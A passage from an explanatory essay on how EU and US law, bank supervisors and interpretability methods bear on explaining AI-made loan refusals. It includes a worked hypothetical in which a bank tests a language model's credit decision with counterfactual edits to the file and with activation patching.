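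The dates come from the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, which include Articles 13 and 26 and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. For AI in products such as medical devices, these sections do not apply until 2 August 2028.

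Article 86 still applies from the general date of 2 August 2026, because the Omnibus neither amends it nor gives it a new date. But it isn't clear that anyone can use it before December 2027. The article covers high-risk systems listed in Annex III, and the rule that makes those systems high-risk won't apply until then. A borrower could argue that the list already exists, and that lawmakers would have postponed the right if they had wanted to.

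The lender has a better argument in Article 111, which the Omnibus also amended. For high-risk systems already on the market before the postponed date, the Act applies to their operators only if the design changes significantly afterwards. Prohibited practices are an exception, and systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Read literally, Article 111 means that a bank using a system sold in 2026 might never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. That would be odd, since lawmakers left the right to an explanation untouched, and a court may have to settle the question.

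A borrower may not know that she has something to ask about. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force* highlights the deployer's duty to inform people, which the Omnibus delayed. Enforcement is also incomplete. Several EU countries have not yet appointed the national authorities that will supervise certain AI systems, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

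For now, a rejected borrower is better off relying on the GDPR where it applies. That could change, because the package that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, which included the AI Omnibus, would also amend the GDPR. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the GDPR amendments were still under negotiation in August 2026.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

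US lenders have had to explain refusals for decades, whether or not they use AI. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rules, Regulation B, a rejected applicant is entitled to the specific principal reasons. "You didn't reach the required score" isn't specific enough. The reasons must accurately describe factors the lender considered, but the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

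A US lender can therefore give "missed payments" as its whole explanation, and the applicant learns only what counted against her. With the explanation that the Court of Justice suggests, she would also learn whether one fewer missed payment would have been enough for approval.

In April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) amended Regulation B. The abstract of the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) lists disparate impact, discouraging people from applying, and special credit programmes as its subjects. The duty to give reasons still applies, since it isn't among them.

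However, applicants can now do less with the reasons they receive under Regulation B. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* explains that the amendment eliminated the "effects test" from 21 July 2026. Under that test, a lending policy could be unlawful because it disadvantaged a protected group, even if the lender didn't intend this. If a notice shows that an applicant's neighbourhood counted against her, she can no longer establish discrimination under Regulation B just by showing that this factor mostly excludes one ethnic group. The change presumably also gives CFPB examiners less reason to look for less discriminatory alternatives to lenders' models.

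### What bank supervisors expect

Supervisors mainly want to know whether a bank understands and controls its own models. In *Managing explanations*, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) discuss how regulators could approach this. The Bank for International Settlements' Financial Stability Institute published the paper, but the views are the authors' own. They define explainability as the extent to which someone can explain a model's output to a human, and acknowledge that large language models are often difficult to explain.

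Supervisors may need better guidance on model risk, the harm a bank can suffer when a model is wrong or staff misuse it, according to the paper covered in Central Banking's *AI ‘explainability’ a growing problem for supervisors*. Regulators may also have to accept a middle ground between how well a model performs and how well a bank can explain it, according to Global Relay's *BIS Report says regulatory action on AI model explainability is imperative*. CDBF's *Explainability of an AI system* notes that the Swiss financial regulator FINMA already treats explainability as a key point for banks that use AI.

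The US banking agencies also revised their guidance on model risk in 2026. Burlingham's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Scale Back ECOA Protections* describes the new approach as more flexible and based on principles. That probably leaves banks more room to decide how much explanation a model needs, but it makes it harder to say in advance what would be too little.

A compromise makes sense for supervisors because a bank can limit its losses from a model it doesn't fully understand, for example by capping the size of the loans the model may approve. But that compromise doesn't help someone whose application the model rejected. The Court of Justice made no exception for models that perform well, so a bank could satisfy its supervisor and still owe a customer an explanation it can't give.

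### A loan refused by a language model

Suppose a bank in Vienna uses a language model to decide on small loans. The model reads the application form and a credit report, and the bank approves the loan if the model gives "approve" a higher score than "refuse". No employee reviews the result. A woman applies for €8,000, and "approve" scores 1.2 lower than "refuse", so the bank refuses. These figures are invented.

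The bank's researchers suspect that two missed phone payments are the reason. They remove the missed payments from a copy of her file, and the score rises to 0.4. Then they patch the outputs of two attention heads from the run on the edited copy into the run on her real file, which raises the score from −1.2 to −0.4.

effect of the two heads = (−0.4 + 1.2) ÷ (0.4 + 1.2) = 50%

Their circuit finding might read:

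> Patching L21H7 and L24H3 from a matched file without missed payments restores 50% of the approve–refuse logit difference.

This would be a respectable result for researchers, but it doesn't tell the applicant what would have got her the loan. The score is still below zero after patching, so the model would still refuse her, yet it approves her when the bank removes the missed payments from her file. The bank can only find this out by changing the file and running the model again.

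| Change to the application | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.2 | Refused |
| Both missed payments removed | 0.4 | Approved |
| One missed payment removed | −0.4 | Refused |
| Loan of €5,000 instead of €8,000 | 0.2 | Approved |
| Income €300 a month higher | −0.9 | Refused |
| Address in a neighbouring postcode | −0.7 | Refused |
| One missed payment removed *and* neighbouring postcode | 0.1 | Approved |

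A letter listing only the single changes that would have led to approval would leave out the postcode, because changing it alone doesn't reverse the decision. But the postcode does affect the score, and someone with one missed payment could get the loan in one district and not in the next. The Court of Justice wants people to understand which of their data the company used, so the letter should include the postcode. The bank may not want to include it, because a postcode can stand in for ethnicity or wealth.

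The bank should also repeat each run with the information in a different order, since a language model's answer can depend on such details. If a score of 0.1 turns negative when the income comes before the address, the bank can't honestly claim that this applicant would have got the loan. Suppose the approvals without the missed payments and for €5,000 hold up in these repeated runs. The bank could then write:

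> We refused your application for a loan of €8,000. An AI system made this decision using your application form and a credit report. Two missed phone payments in the report and the size of the loan counted most against you. Your income and postcode also affected the decision. The system would have approved your application if the report had shown no missed payments, or if you had asked for €5,000. If the report is wrong about the missed payments, or you disagree with the decision, you can ask a member of staff to review it.

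Almost nothing in this letter comes from the circuit finding.

| What the applicant needs to know | How the bank can find out |
|---|---|
| Which of her data the model received, and from where | Keep a record of the input |
| Which data counted most | Change one item at a time and run the model again |
| What would have led to an approval | Search for changes that reverse the decision |
| Whether the missed payments really happened | Ask her and the credit agency |
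| Whether a rule or a person also affected the result | Check the rest of the bank's procedure |

For a US applicant, the bank could shorten the letter to the missed payments and the size of the loan, as long as those were the principal reasons. If the postcode was also a principal reason, the bank would have to include it.

The bank can run the edited file through the model, so its explanation to the applicant doesn't need to rely on the model's answer when asked why the loan was refused, or on a natural language autoencoder's description of the activations. Both the answer and the description could be fluent but false.

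Model internals would be more useful for finding things to test. The application form also contains the applicant's first name, which the bank may not have thought to change. If researchers found that components with a large effect on the decision were also active for foreign names, the bank could run her file again with a different name. If the decision changed, the bank would have to say so in the letter. It would also have evidence that its model may discriminate, which is a much more serious problem than the letter.

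### Whether a technical explanation serves the customer

The GDPR requires an explanation so that people can contest a decision, and a description of how a model works may not help them do that. The applicant could argue that the missed payments never happened, that her postcode shouldn't count, or that the bank didn't follow its own rules. Knowing which heads carried the information about the missed payments doesn't support any of these arguments. It also doesn't show whether refusing people with two missed phone payments is fair or sensible, which may be what she most wants to dispute.

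The bank also chooses which explanation to send, and it has an interest in the outcome. It could truthfully tell her that it would have approved a smaller loan and leave out the postcode. Circuits can widen the choice further, as the rival circuits for the Mary task showed. A customer cannot know which other explanations the company could have given.

These are good reasons not to send customers technical explanations, but technical evidence is still necessary. The short, readable explanation CK received apparently didn't describe the assessment that led to the refusal, and a plainer letter wouldn't have fixed that. When a company says it is describing the procedure it "actually applied", it is making a claim about its system, and somebody has to be able to test it.

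The applicant therefore needs the letter, while the data protection authority needs the original input, the exact version of the model and the results of the repeated runs. The GDPR already lets authorities demand all the information they need for their work. For most loan decisions, these records would probably be enough without a circuit. An authority would have more reason to look inside the model if it suspected an influence that nobody could isolate by editing the file, such as the model's inference about the applicant's background from the way she wrote.

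Even then, the authority will usually look at a case only after someone complains, and most people won't go to court over a €10 phone contract. CK did, and the Court of Justice gave its judgment more than five years after an Austrian court first ruled that the company owed her a better explanation.
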